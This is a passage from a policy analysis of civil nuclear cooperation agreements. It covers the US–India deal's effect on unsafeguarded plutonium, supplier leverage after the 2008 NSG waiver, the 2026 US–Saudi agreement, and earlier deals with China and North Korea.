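Both estimates of the fall also assume that without the deal India would have had enough uranium to run all 16 unsafeguarded reactors, which the shortage makes doubtful. At normal burn-up, a tonne of uranium yields about 3.85 kg of plutonium, so if the power stations had only 255 tonnes of Indian uranium to share, they would make about 980 kg of plutonium a year. With imports fuelling the safeguarded reactors, the eight still outside safeguards could use all 255 tonnes and make the same 980 kg. The deal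 would then not have reduced unsafeguarded plutonium.

The dispute therefore depends largely on how much uranium India could have mined. If India could soon have mined enough for all its reactors, the deal made hundreds of kilograms of plutonium a year unavailable for weapons, and imports freed little uranium that India could not have mined itself. If mining would have stayed near 300 tonnes, that reduction in plutonium mostly disappears, and the freed uranium becomes a serious concern. Neither side can consistently assume that the shortage was permanent in one calculation and temporary in the other.

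### Tellis's reply

Tellis, who was at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, argued that the shortage was temporary. India had cut spending on mines and mills in the early 1990s and was now reversing the cuts. It had about 78,000 tonnes of uranium in the ground, and Tellis calculated that it would need 26,381 to 35,690 tonnes to fuel every existing and planned heavy-water reactor for life, with eight of them making weapons plutonium in a quarter of their cores. Those eight reactors could make more than 12,000 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, enough for over 2,000 bombs. If India could build an arsenal that size from its own uranium, imports would not give it any military option it lacked.

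Tellis was probably right that India could eventually expand its mines, but its reactors needed fuel in the meantime. By Tellis's own figures, the eight reactors and the two weapons reactors would need at least 20,900 tonnes of uranium over about 30 years. That averages almost 700 tonnes a year, more than twice what India was mining, not counting fuel for any other power station. While local opposition delayed the mines, imports could still have allowed weapons work that would otherwise have forced India to give up a great deal of electricity.

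Tellis also denied that India wanted the largest arsenal it could build. He estimated that it was separating 24 to 40 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, although its three reprocessing plants could nominally handle 250 tonnes of spent fuel. He took the spare capacity as proof of restraint. But CIRUS and Dhruva together discharged only about 36 tonnes of fuel a year, so using the spare capacity could not have produced more weapons-grade plutonium from their fuel. India's decision not to build more weapons reactors sooner is better evidence of restraint. The government had considered a second reactor like Dhruva after its 1998 tests, but in 2008 it still had only CIRUS and Dhruva.

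Tellis also answered critics who said that selling India fuel would break Article I of the NPT by freeing Indian uranium for weapons. The article forbids the nuclear-weapon states from assisting anyone else's weapons programme "in any way". Tellis replied that the treaty allows exports to safeguarded facilities, and that several countries had sold India fuel on that basis before. He added that the critics' reading would rule out almost all trade with India, because almost any trade frees resources. Importing oil or clean coal technology, for example, also reduces the amount of uranium India needs for electricity.

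Tellis has the better legal case, given the treaty's text and the earlier sales, but his comparison with oil leaves out differences of degree that matter for policy. Imported uranium replaces, tonne for tonne, the material that a weapons reactor needs. Oil replaces uranium only if a power station would otherwise have used uranium to generate the same electricity. Ordinary trade only adds to national income, which the government might spend on anything. A supplier can reasonably worry about uraniumexports without banning ordinary trade, and the same distinction would apply to AI chips.

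### Three streams and a grey zone

Robertson and Carlson argue in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* that India's plan to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities produced three groups: civilian and safeguarded, civilian and unsafeguarded, and military. Nuclear material can pass between them in ways that outsiders cannot track.

The middle group matters most for freed capacity. A power reactor outside safeguards looks civilian because it supplies electricity to the public, but India may legally use its plutonium for weapons. If imports leave more Indian uranium for such a reactor, no inspector will see whether its operators use the fuel for power, weapons or both. Breeders pose the same problem because they also produce both electricity and unsafeguarded plutonium.

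India holds a large strategic reserve of separated reactor-grade plutonium outside safeguards. Ahmed (2017), in *India's Nuclear Exceptionalism*, cites an estimate of about 5.1 tonnes. India may intend it as breeder fuel, but Ahmed, a Pakistani scholar, argues that Pakistan has to plan for the possibility that India will use it in bombs.

Carlson (2018) argues in *India's Nuclear Safeguards* that India's arrangements create an "unverified grey zone" between military and civilian material, and that the IAEA cannot confirm that safeguarded material brings no military benefit. His concern goes beyond freed uranium, because the safeguards agreement's provisions on mixing and exchanging material could, in some circumstances, let safeguarded items contribute to unsafeguarded stocks. His argument is about what inspectors can verify and is not evidence that India has used these provisions to make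 weapons.

Before this criticism, India had said in its separation plan that civilian facilities would no longer take part in strategic work. Its account of how the weapons programme began attributes the overlap between civilian and strategic work to history. Indian officials also told Arms Control Today in 2008 that the deal would not significantly affect their production of weapons-grade plutonium.

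Those replies address India's intentions better than they address verification. India keeps its fissile material stocks secret, so nobody outside the government can check the assurance about production. Kakodkar, the atomic energy chief who had ruled out safeguards on the breeder, openly confirmed the overlap there. Ahmed quotes him as saying that the programme had to stay off the civilian list both for energy security and "for maintaining the minimum credible deterrent".

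Robertson and Carlson recommend that India give up the options that let safeguarded items help produce unsafeguarded material, and put the most sensitive parts of its power industry under continuous safeguards. These steps would shrink the grey zone and bring more plutonium under inspection. But imported fuel would still replace Indian uranium, which India could then send to a military reactor. Only a limit on military production would prevent that, and India had refused one.

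### India's arsenal since 2008

Enough time has passed to compare the critics' forecasts with events. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that India had about 190 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Some earlier estimates count warheads, while others count the bombs India could make from its plutonium.

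| Source and date of estimate | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Tellis, 2006 | Possible bombs, at about 6 kg of plutonium each | 65–91 |
| Arms Control Today, end of 2007 | Possible bombs, at 8 kg each or less | 67 to just over 100 |
| Rajaraman, start of 2008 | Possible bombs, at 5 kg each | 130 |
| Arms Control Today, 2008 | Operational warheads | A few dozen |
| Kristensen and Korda, January 2026 | Warheads | About 190 |

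If India had enough plutonium for 67 to 130 bombs at the start of 2008, its arsenal has grown from that level by only three to seven weapons a year. If the starting point is instead the few dozen warheads that were operational, the growth is eight or nine a year. Cirincione's forecast of several dozen a year was much too high, since even two dozen a year would have added more than 400 weapons by 2026. Arms Control Today came closer when it suggested that India's plans implied 200 warheads or more, but it said India could reach that level within several years, and India was still slightly below it after 18.

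One reason is that the breeder arrived about 15 years late, so the fivefold increase in weapons-grade plutonium that Rajaraman expected has not happened yet. CIRUS also closed in 2010, so Dhruva is the only one of the two old weapons reactors still running.

Those two reactors could have made enough plutonium for the 190 warheads SIPRI estimates India has, even if imports freed no uranium. Estimates of the weapons-grade plutonium India had available at the start of 2008 range from 540 to 648 kg. If Dhruva then made 23 kg a year for 18 years and CIRUS made 9 kg a year until it closed, the total would now be about 980 to 1,090 kg, enough for about 196 to 218 warheads at 5 kg each. This calculation assumes that Dhruva ran as well as it had before. It is also not fully independent of SIPRI's estimate, which is based partly on fissile material production.

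India also had reasons unrelated to the deal to expand its arsenal. Tellis reports that the government ordered more fissile material after the 1998 tests, and that Indian sources spoke of roughly doubling production of weapons-grade plutonium. This was years before the two governments announced the deal. According to Kristensen and Korda, India has put more resources over the past decade into longer-range weapons that appear to be aimed at China, though its rivalry with Pakistan still strongly influences its planning.

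Pakistan asked the United States for a similar deal but did not get one. In 2006 Mian and colleagues estimated that it had enough highly enriched uranium for about 65 weapons, and SIPRI now puts its arsenal at about 170. Pakistan's arsenal therefore grew substantially without such a deal to free its resources.

The comparison is imperfect because Pakistan was reacting to India. In April 2006 the body in charge of Pakistan's nuclear weapons said that the US–India agreement would let India make large amounts of weapons material in unsafeguarded reactors, and promised that Pakistan would meet its own deterrence needs. Freed capacity can thus contribute to an arms race even if a state never uses it for weapons, because rivals plan for what that state could do.

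Imports may have had a military effect even though India's arsenal grew only modestly. Without them, India might eventually have cut the weapons programme's share of uranium to keep its power stations running. India might also have used the domestic uranium freed by imports for submarine fuel, or built up unsafeguarded plutonium without turning it into warheads. Outsiders would need the fuel records of the eight power reactors that India kept outside safeguards to find out, and the deal gives nobody the right to see them.

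## Who holds leverage once supply begins

The United States had the most influence over India's nuclear choices before September 2008, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) still barred nuclear sales to India. The waiver Washington obtained that month let every NSG member sell to India. After that, the United States could still withhold its own fuel and reactors, but India could buy both elsewhere.

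In the 2000s, Indian negotiators wanted more than one fuel supplier and written protection against a cut-off, because India had been cut off before. An American company had built India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, in the 1960s, and the United States had agreed to supply the fuel. The United States stopped supplying it after India's 1974 nuclear test and the American export law of 1978, and France took over in the early 1980s.

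### How the waiver changed the bargaining

The NSG decides by consensus, so before the waiver any member could keep the embargo in place by objecting to an exemption. India therefore needed Washington to win over several dozen governments. The first American draft, in March 2006, would have let a government sell to India only if it was satisfied that India still fully met its non-proliferation commitments. The Congressional Research Service records that the United States revised a later draft after consulting India, and that the August 2008 version required members only to stay in contact about such matters.

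Several governments wanted the waiver to state that supply would end if India tested a weapon, and to ban transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The final text includes neither provision. It describes the exemption as "based on" Indian commitments, including the moratorium on testing, and calls for restraint in transfers of the sensitive technologies. Some governments said a 5 September statement by India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, had persuaded them, although it only repeated existing policy. A day earlier, a spokesman for his party had said India was ready to test "a hundred times" if its national interest required it.

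If India tested a nuclear weapon, NSG members could meet and agree to stop supplying it. New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption "null and void", but it was speaking only for itself. A collective cut-off needs consensus, as lifting the embargo did, so a single member that wants to keep supplying India can block it. Each government can still end its own sales.

The change weakened Congress almost immediately. France signed a nuclear agreement with India on 30 September 2008, the day before the US Senate voted on the American one. By then, a refusal would mainly have kept American companies out of a market their own government had opened to competitors.

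Washington obtained one restriction after the waiver. Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, supported the agreement partly because Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice promised to seek an NSG ban on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT. In June 2011 the NSG made NPT membership a condition of such sales, which excludes India. This was easier to agree on than a fuel cut-off would be, because France had already left the technology out of its agreement with India and no member was known to plan to sell it there.

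### What a nuclear test would trigger

The texts differ in how directly they deal with a new Indian test.

| Text | Mention of a test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hyde Act, 2006 | Explicit | The waiver of US export law lapses once the president determines that India has tested |
| US–India 123 agreement | None | Either side may end the agreement on a year's notice, stop cooperation sooner if consultations fail, and ask for its exports back |
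| NSG waiver, 2008 | Notes India's moratorium | Members consult, and may agree by consensus to stop supply |
| India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA | None | Safeguards continue, but India may take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stops |

The Hyde Act has the clearest rule, but it binds the American president, not India. Without the waiver, US law again bars major nuclear exports to India. Other suppliers don't have to follow that law, though Congress made it US policy to urge them to stop as well when it approved the 123 agreement in 2008.

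The 123 agreement is more favourable to India. Before ending cooperation, the two governments must consult and consider whether the action that prompted the move was a response to a changed security environment or to similar actions by other states. If China or Pakistan tested first, India could use this clause to argue that its own test was justified, though the United States would still have the right to end cooperation.

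The United States may also demand the return of anything it has supplied, along with plutonium made from it. It would first have to consult India about keeping Indian reactors running, and then pay fair market value and the costs of removal. Unused fuel could be returned, but a large reactor that had operated for years would be hard to ship back. This right is the strongest remedy in the agreement, but it has very little to apply to because it covers only American exports, and no US company has sold India a reactor since the deal (Arms Control Association, 2026).

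Even if every foreign supplier cut India off, the damage would be limited. Nuclear power provides about 3% of India's electricity, and about 73% of its operating nuclear capacity is under safeguards, so India would lose roughly 2% of its electricity if all the safeguarded reactors stopped. By contrast, Taiwan's officials, who gave in to American pressure in 1977, expected nuclear power to supply half of the island's electricity. India wants 100 GW of nuclear capacity by 2047, more than eleven times what it has now, so foreign suppliers could gain influence if much of that expansion depends on their fuel.

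India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, but this is weak evidence that the deal restrains it, because its testing moratorium was already seven years old when the two governments announced the deal in 2005.

### Fuel reserves and "corrective measures"

In the 123 agreement, the United States repeated the fuel assurances it had given India in 2006. It would help India negotiate a fuel supply agreement with the IAEA and build a strategic fuel reserve. If supply still failed, the two governments would convene friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore it. Read literally, this commitment would oblige Washington to help India find other sellers even if the United States itself had cut off supply.

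The Bush administration denied that its assurances were meant to protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. It told Congress that they were political commitments without legal force, and that they covered only disruptions that were not India's fault, such as a trade dispute or the failure of a company. The agreement does not contain an exception for tests, so each government could describe the promise differently at home.

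A buyer with a large fuel reserve can ignore a short embargo. The eight domestic reactors that India opened to inspectors under the deal use about 240 tonnes of uranium a year in total, so the 300 tonnes that India bought from the French company AREVA would run them for 15 months. The agreement refers to a reserve that would guard against disruption "over the lifetime of India's reactors", which could mean as much as 9,600 tonnes for a 40-year life. Congress wanted a much smaller reserve, in line with reasonable operating needs, but it had no control over what India bought from other countries.

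The preamble to India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA (INFCIRC/754) also makes reliable access to the international fuel market an "essential basis" of India's consent to safeguards. Under the preamble, India may take undefined "corrective measures" to keep its reactors running if foreign fuel stops. Anil Kakodkar, India's atomic energy chief, called these measures "unspecified sovereign actions".

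On a harmless reading, India would run the reactors on its own uranium, which would come under safeguards once it entered a listed reactor. Critics feared that India would instead remove reactors from safeguards to use fuel that suppliers or inspectors would otherwise control.

The legal arguments go against the critics' reading. Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA said in 2008 that the specific clauses on termination override any general ones. The US State Department reported that India regarded the deal's safeguards as lasting "in perpetuity". It also said that corrective measures could not weaken safeguards on American exports, even after the 123 agreement ended. If IAEA inspections failed, the two governments would have to arrange substitute safeguards for those exports.

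The vague wording still gives India some bargaining power. A supplier that stopped fuel to punish a nuclear test would risk India restricting inspections in response. India had made the same link before any reactor joined the list, when Kakodkar said in July 2008 that it would identify a facility as civilian only if that facility benefited from full nuclear cooperation. Because India opened the 14 reactors to inspection in stages until 2014, it could have stopped partway if suppliers had failed to deliver.

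### Who sold fuel and reactors

Russia's terms with India show how competition weakens the threat of a cut-off. Russia signed a nuclear agreement with India in December 2008 and a broader one a year later. The second gave India advance consent to reprocess spent fuel and committed Russia to keep supplying fuel even if the agreement ended. The United States had offered no comparable guarantee. Russia's export decree still allows nuclear sales to India only for use in safeguarded facilities.

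No single seller had much leverage over India's heavy-water reactors, because several countries supplied natural uranium or were preparing to, and uranium from one could replace that from another. Besides the AREVA purchase, India signed a fuel contract with the Russian company TVEL in February 2009. Kazakhstan's state uranium company began supplying natural uranium under a six-year arrangement made the same year. Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test, signed an agreement in 2010 that provided for uranium sales. India also reached agreements with Namibia and Mongolia that could lead to mining there.

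A supplier of large light-water reactors has more influence, because these reactors need enriched uranium in fuel assemblies made for their design. Only Russia has this position in India on a large scale. Business Standard's *Russia's Rosatom offers nuclear power plants to India for 100 GW target* (2026) quotes an executive of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, as saying that Rosatom is the only foreign company building a nuclear power station in India. Two of its reactors at Kudankulam are operating and four more are in progress. Mint's *NTPC seeks ₹1.5-trillion Rosatom tie-up for six nuclear reactors* reports that NTPC, an Indian state-run power company, has proposed building another six with Rosatom at an estimated cost of ₹1.5 trillion. These six would come under a 2014 agreement between the Indian and Russian governments for 12 reactors.

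France signed early with India but has built nothing there so far. AREVA and India's state nuclear operator agreed in 2009 to discuss up to six reactors and signed a framework agreement for the first two in December 2010.

### Why American firms gained little

The United States also expected contracts. In a letter of 10 September 2008, India's foreign secretary stated an intention to buy American reactors with a total capacity of at least 10,000 MW, more than all of India's nuclear power stations produce today. He made the purchase subject to acceptable technical and commercial terms, so the letter did not give American companies an order.

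India also reportedly held back contracts until the United States settled the terms for reprocessing American-supplied fuel. The two governments signed that arrangement on 30 July 2010. In August, India's parliament adopted a law on nuclear accidents that discouraged American companies from selling reactors.

Most countries with nuclear power make the operator of a plant responsible for accident damage and protect the companies that supplied it. This makes it easier for victims to claim and for suppliers to get insurance. Under India's 2010 law, the operator paid victims first but could then recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. Many Indians wanted this because of the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned chemical plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people and led to compensation they considered far too low. Suppliers also worried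 that the law left them open to lawsuits under other Indian legislation.

American officials asked India to bring its law into line with the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, a treaty that places liability on the operator. India signed the treaty in October 2010 and insisted that its law was compatible. In November 2011 it published regulations under the law, but the State Department said these did not settle the matter. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh offered to address American complaints only within the existing law. The Pittsburgh-based reactor company Westinghouse and India's state operator still agreed in a June 2012 memorandum to negotiate preliminary work.

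In 2015 President Barack Obama and Singh's successor, Narendra Modi, announced an understanding on liability based on an Indian insurance pool, and India ratified the convention the following year. The two governments hoped that Westinghouse would sign a contract for six reactors at Kovvada in Andhra Pradesh by June 2017. But Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017 after large cost overruns on reactors in the United States, so liability was not the only obstacle.

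India replaced the 2010 law in December 2025 with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. The new law opens nuclear power to private companies. It also removes the operator's automatic right to recover money from a supplier over defective equipment, though the two can still include such a right in their contract. The government published draft rules for consultation in August 2026.

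This meets the main American complaint after 15 years, but it has not yet produced a sale. Business Today's *Westinghouse plans 18 nuclear power plants in India by 2047* reports that Westinghouse was still discussing the six Kovvada reactors in September 2026. One of Mint's unnamed sources said that foreign companies were interested in India after the SHANTI Act but did not want to compete through tenders. Agreements between governments avoid tenders, which again favours Rosatom.

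The liability law applied to Russia and France too, and both complained about it. Russia already had a site, two reactors under construction and a state-owned builder, so it was better placed to accept the risk. Russia gained most of the reactor business, although the United States had done most of the diplomatic work to open the Indian market.

### India's bid to join the NSG

Obama announced in 2010 that the United States would support full membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) for India, which applied in May 2016. China objected that members should belong to the NPT, and under the group's consensus rule one objection is enough to block an applicant. The Arms Control Association listed 48 members in September 2026, the same number as when India applied, and India is still not among them.

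Membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) would give India a say in future export rules, including a vote on whether Pakistan could join. It would add little to India's access to reactors or uranium, because the waiver already allows those sales. As a member, India could also block a consensus to end its own supply after a nuclear test. The United States has backed India's membership, which would remove the last prospect of a collective NSG cut-off.

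### Competition for Saudi Arabia's reactors

Saudi Arabia has used the prospect of rival suppliers to resist American conditions. It is a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT and plans to build its first two power reactors. By July 2024 it had reportedly approved bidders from China, France, South Korea and Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. American negotiators had asked the kingdom for years to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing. Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) notes that Riyadh had long said it could turn to China or Russia instead.

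The two governments signed a 123 agreement on 22 July 2026 that would last about 30 years and contains none of these conditions. The United States accepted a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out, in place of the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could enter "covered sites", where the two countries cooperate, at the same short notice as under the Protocol, but the Arms Control Association concludes from the text that they would not gain the Protocol's access to undeclared sites elsewhere in the country. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has called the inspection terms satisfactory. They may well be adequate for monitoring American equipment, but Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s did not depend on equipment at sites its suppliers were watching.

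The agreement postpones the decision on enrichment. The two governments would first spend two years on a joint study, and uranium covered by the agreement could be enriched only if both then consented in writing. Enrichment would be limited to 5% uranium-235 at first, and the limit could rise to 20% after a second study. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Even if the study advises against a plant, Saudi Arabia could reportedly build one alone or with another supplier after ten years, and that plant would probably be outside the bilateral safeguards agreement.

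Supporters of the deal argue that refusing these terms would have given the market to Russia and China. The argument is plausible for reactors. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, agrees that other suppliers would be keen to step in and have historically asked for fewer assurances. She also points out that only two of the 26 American 123 agreements in force, those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan, meet the full "gold standard", which requires a country to adopt the Additional Protocol and forgo enrichment and reprocessing.

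The argument is much weaker for enrichment. Neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in giving customers enrichment technology, and NSG guidelines make the Additional Protocol, or a comparable regional arrangement, a condition of supplying it. Rosatom also has reason to refuse because it prefers to sell fuel for the life of its reactors. Washington therefore conceded the possibility of enrichment though no rival was known to have offered it. Competition helps explain why Washington dropped its demand for the Additional Protocol, but the wish to win contracts for American companies and strengthen ties with Riyadh probably mattered too.

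The agreement includes terms meant to avoid the result in India. Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle, and two classified side letters reportedly add a period of exclusivity for American firms. If these terms work, the United States would keep more influence than it has in India, because Saudi Arabia would depend on American reactors and fuel. But the two governments can add foreign companies to the list of qualified suppliers, and the published text does not specify how long any exclusivity would last.

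President Donald Trump tried to add a condition after the signing. On 23 July he said the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such requirement, and he sent it to Congress unchanged on 24 August.

In October, Democratic senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced a resolution to block the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement. WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reported in early December 2026 that a close vote was imminent. The agreement was due to take effect after 14 December unless both chambers voted to block it, a decision Trump could veto. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the agreement would probably enter into force, but the next Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, could make it difficult to carry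 out.

Concessions to Saudi Arabia may lead to concessions to other countries. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States, but that agreement lets it seek new terms if a neighbour gets a better deal from the United States.

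## Nuclear cooperation offered to China, North Korea and Iran

The United States has made nuclear deals with three governments it distrusted, as well as with India and Saudi Arabia, which it wanted as partners. In 1985 it agreed to let American companies sell reactors to China. In 1994 it promised North Korea two reactors if it froze its existing ones, and in 2015 it and five other powers offered Iran sanctions relief in return for limits on enrichment. China accepted the fewest limits and was the only one of the three to get a working reactor design from its deal.

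### China's refusal of inspectors

The United States began helping China in 1981 with advice on regulating nuclear safety, while diplomats started work on a cooperation agreement. To meet American conditions, senior Chinese leaders committed the country to non-proliferation in principle, according to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026). China joined the IAEA in January 1984, although it still opposed the NPT and American officials suspected it of helping Pakistan build a bomb.

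US law does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards, but American negotiators still asked China to accept IAEA safeguards on whatever American companies supplied. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015) quotes Kenneth Adelman, then head of the US arms control agency, as telling President Ronald Reagan that the Chinese "adamantly refused". Article 8 of the 1985 agreement therefore states that bilateral safeguards "are not required" between two nuclear-weapon states, and leaves diplomats to arrange visits and exchanges of information later. Representative Edward Markey, now a senator trying to block the Saudi agreement, objected that even Britain, America's closest ally, had accepted safeguards.

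The terms on reprocessing were vague too. American law required China to get approval before reprocessing American fuel, which China saw as infringing its sovereignty. The two governments settled on a promise to consult immediately and seek agreement within six months. Adelman assured Reagan that China could not reprocess without American consent. Thomas Roberts, acting chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, agreed that the text met the law but would have preferred it to state the American right of consent clearly.

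The agreement did not include China's promises about its own exports. Premier Zhao Ziyang said in January 1984 that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons, and a year later Vice Premier Li Peng said it would not do so in the future. According to Markey, the American negotiator Richard Kennedy wrote down his understanding of Chinese policy, and Chinese officials nodded but signed nothing.

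### Thirteen years before exports could begin

Congress approved the agreement in December 1985 but barred exports until the president certified that the visits and exchanges of information would effectively ensure peaceful use, that China had given more details of its non-proliferation policy, and that the United States remained free to refuse reprocessing. Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made that certification. President Bill Clinton later explained that questions had continued about contacts between Chinese entities and Pakistan's weapons programme. After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and demanded clear assurances that China was not helping any other state to get nuclear explosives.

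The suspicions were well founded. According to a 2001 Pentagon report, China had supplied Pakistan with nuclear material, expertise and critical help with its nuclear facilities. China may also have given Pakistan a weapon design. It supplied Iran with two small research reactors and, in 1991, with uranium hexafluoride, which Iran used for centrifuge research.

China changed its policy during the 1990s, beginning with joining the NPT in 1992. In May 1996, after American officials learned that a Chinese company had sold Pakistan magnets for centrifuges, China promised not to assist facilities outside safeguards. In October 1997, just before President Jiang Zemin met Clinton in Washington, China joined the Zangger Committee of nuclear exporters and promised in a confidential letter to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. That year it also agreed to cancel the sale of a uranium hexafluoride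 plant to Iran and suspended the sale of two power reactors. Clinton's *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (1998) set out the certifications on 12 January, and exports became possible on 18 March.

The timing is good evidence that the offer influenced China's dealings with Iran. China had asked for the agreement to take effect, and the Clinton administration treated certification as the centrepiece of the summit. China also wanted to repair relations after 1989, so reactors were not its only reason. China appears to have kept its promise on Iran, since American intelligence reports covering 1997 to 2011 give no sign of Chinese nuclear cooperation there. But the promise came late, because Iran already had the Chinese hexafluoride and built the cancelled plant itself with the help of Chinese designs.

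The United States had less success with China's nuclear exports to Pakistan. By 2015 China had built two power reactors there and agreed to build three more. All five would be under safeguards, but the NSG's rules forbid new sales to Pakistan because it has other facilities that are not. When China joined the NSG in 2004, the other members accepted the plants it had already started in Pakistan. The State Department said this exception was not open-ended and that China's continued building was inconsistent with its commitments.

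### What China has to open

China's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1989, allows the Agency to apply safeguards to nuclear material in any facility on a list that China provides. China chooses which facilities to list and may leave out civilian as well as military ones. Unlike India, it may also remove facilities from its list. The IAEA does not have to inspect every listed facility, and in nuclear-weapon states it has usually inspected only a few, because it needs its limited budget for countries that have promised not to build weapons.

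The United States and Britain first offered voluntary agreements of this kind in 1967, largely to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The agreements were never meant to limit weapons. China added an Additional Protocol in 2002, which gives the IAEA more information, but a secret Chinese enrichment plant for weapons would still not violate any safeguards rule.

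A supplier that wants to know what happens to its own exports therefore needs separate terms with China. In May 1998 the United States and China signed a memorandum that provided for annual visits to reactors. If the visitors found a discrepancy, the two governments would consult about changing the number of visits. Australia has sold uranium to China under a 2007 agreement and reported that all its material was "satisfactorily accounted for" in 2013. That finding does not cover China's uranium from other sources.

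### From plutonium to know-how

Even after 1998, exports were slow to start. By April 2000, the US Department of Energy had reportedly held up 16 applications because it wanted a general promise that China would not pass on American technology, while China offered only case-by-case promises. The two governments agreed on a procedure in 2003.

In 2007, Westinghouse signed a contract to sell China four of its AP1000 reactors, announced at $8 billion. It also agreed to transfer the design so that Chinese companies could build later reactors themselves. Those companies developed a larger version, the CAP1400, which China could export under the contract. The Congressional Research Service noted that, without this technology, China was not generally thought to have had a competitive reactor for export.

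The 1985 agreement was due to expire at the end of 2015, and cooperation would then have stopped, as the opening statement at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Civil Nuclear Agreement with China* (2015) noted. The Obama administration had negotiated a 30-year successor with more detailed monitoring. If either government had concerns about IAEA safeguards on transferred material, the two would review facility designs, exchange records and name people who could inspect the accounts. They would also share information each year on by-products such as tritium, which can make warheads more powerful.

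The United States also gave up some control by consenting in advance to China reprocessing American-supplied fuel, subject to further arrangements, at sites that are under safeguards or eligible for them. Since the IAEA does not inspect every eligible site, China could meet this condition at a plant that no IAEA inspector visits. American officials would then depend on the agreement's own provisions for tracking material and visiting sites.

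Henry Sokolski, who also wants a stricter reading of the NPT, argued that inspectors could not give timely warning if China seized a large stock of civilian plutonium for weapons. The Congressional Research Service thought China was unlikely to do so because it already had an estimated 1.8 tonnes of military plutonium, no country had made its weapons plutonium in light-water reactors, and the Pentagon expected the Chinese arsenal to stay limited. The Pentagon's forecast was wrong, as China had about 250 warheads then and the Stockholm institute SIPRI estimated at least 600 by January 2025. This increase weakens the argument that China had no use for more plutonium, although nobody has publicly shown that American reactors or fuel contributed to it.

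In October 2018, the U.S. Department of Energy restricted nuclear exports to China to prevent what it called the "illegal diversion" of civilian technology to military use. The United States was more worried about the transfer of knowledge than of nuclear material. The Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China* (2018) explains that American officials feared China would use small reactor designs to power disputed islands in the South China Sea, floating power stations and submarines. A 2015 government assessment had already warned that the AP1000's unusual sealed pumps might help China's naval reactor programme. Inspectors can count fuel rods, but they cannot tell whether engineers are using what they learned at a civilian power station to design submarines.

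The public evidence for this concern was limited. Officials mostly described what China might do, and the Department of Energy referred to new, unpublished intelligence. Officials cited only one criminal case, in which prosecutors had charged the state-owned China General Nuclear Power Corporation (CGN) and an American engineer with developing nuclear material in China without US authorisation. The engineer pleaded guilty in 2017. According to the indictment, the purpose was to help CGN design and make reactor components faster.

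Under the new policy, officials would normally refuse new technology transfers, assistance with small or advanced reactor designs, and almost all exports to CGN. They would normally approve nuclear material for other buyers and equipment for AP1000 reactors under construction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* (2018) also requires officials to check the end user before approving equipment.

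In June 2025 the Commerce Department went further and suspended licences for parts and equipment used in Chinese nuclear power plants, as Marine Link's *US Suspends Licenses to Ship Nuclear Plant Components to China* (2025) reports. The suspension was part of a trade war, and analysts told the South China Morning Post that it would not stop China's reactor programme and that American suppliers might lose a large market. The 2015 agreement runs until 2045, but it only makes exports possible, and American officials still decide on each licence. The United States got its clearest results, China's promises about Iran, while it was still withholding reactors. A threat to stop supply is much weaker now that Chinese companies can build the Westinghouse design.

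### North Korea's freeze

North Korea had nuclear facilities that it could stop using, so the United States could ask it for more than promises about exports. It had joined the NPT in 1985 but admitted inspectors only in 1992. It told them that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, but IAEA laboratories found signs of several operations in samples taken there.

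In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites where it suspected North Korea was storing nuclear waste. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements needed to work out how much plutonium it had made earlier. The rods held an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, more than three significant quantities. The United States considered air strikes before former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June and helped restart negotiations.

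The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze, and eventually dismantle, its working reactor, two larger reactors it was building, and its reprocessing plant. The United States would organise construction of two light-water reactors of about 1,000 MW each, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was complete, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year to replace the energy it was giving up.

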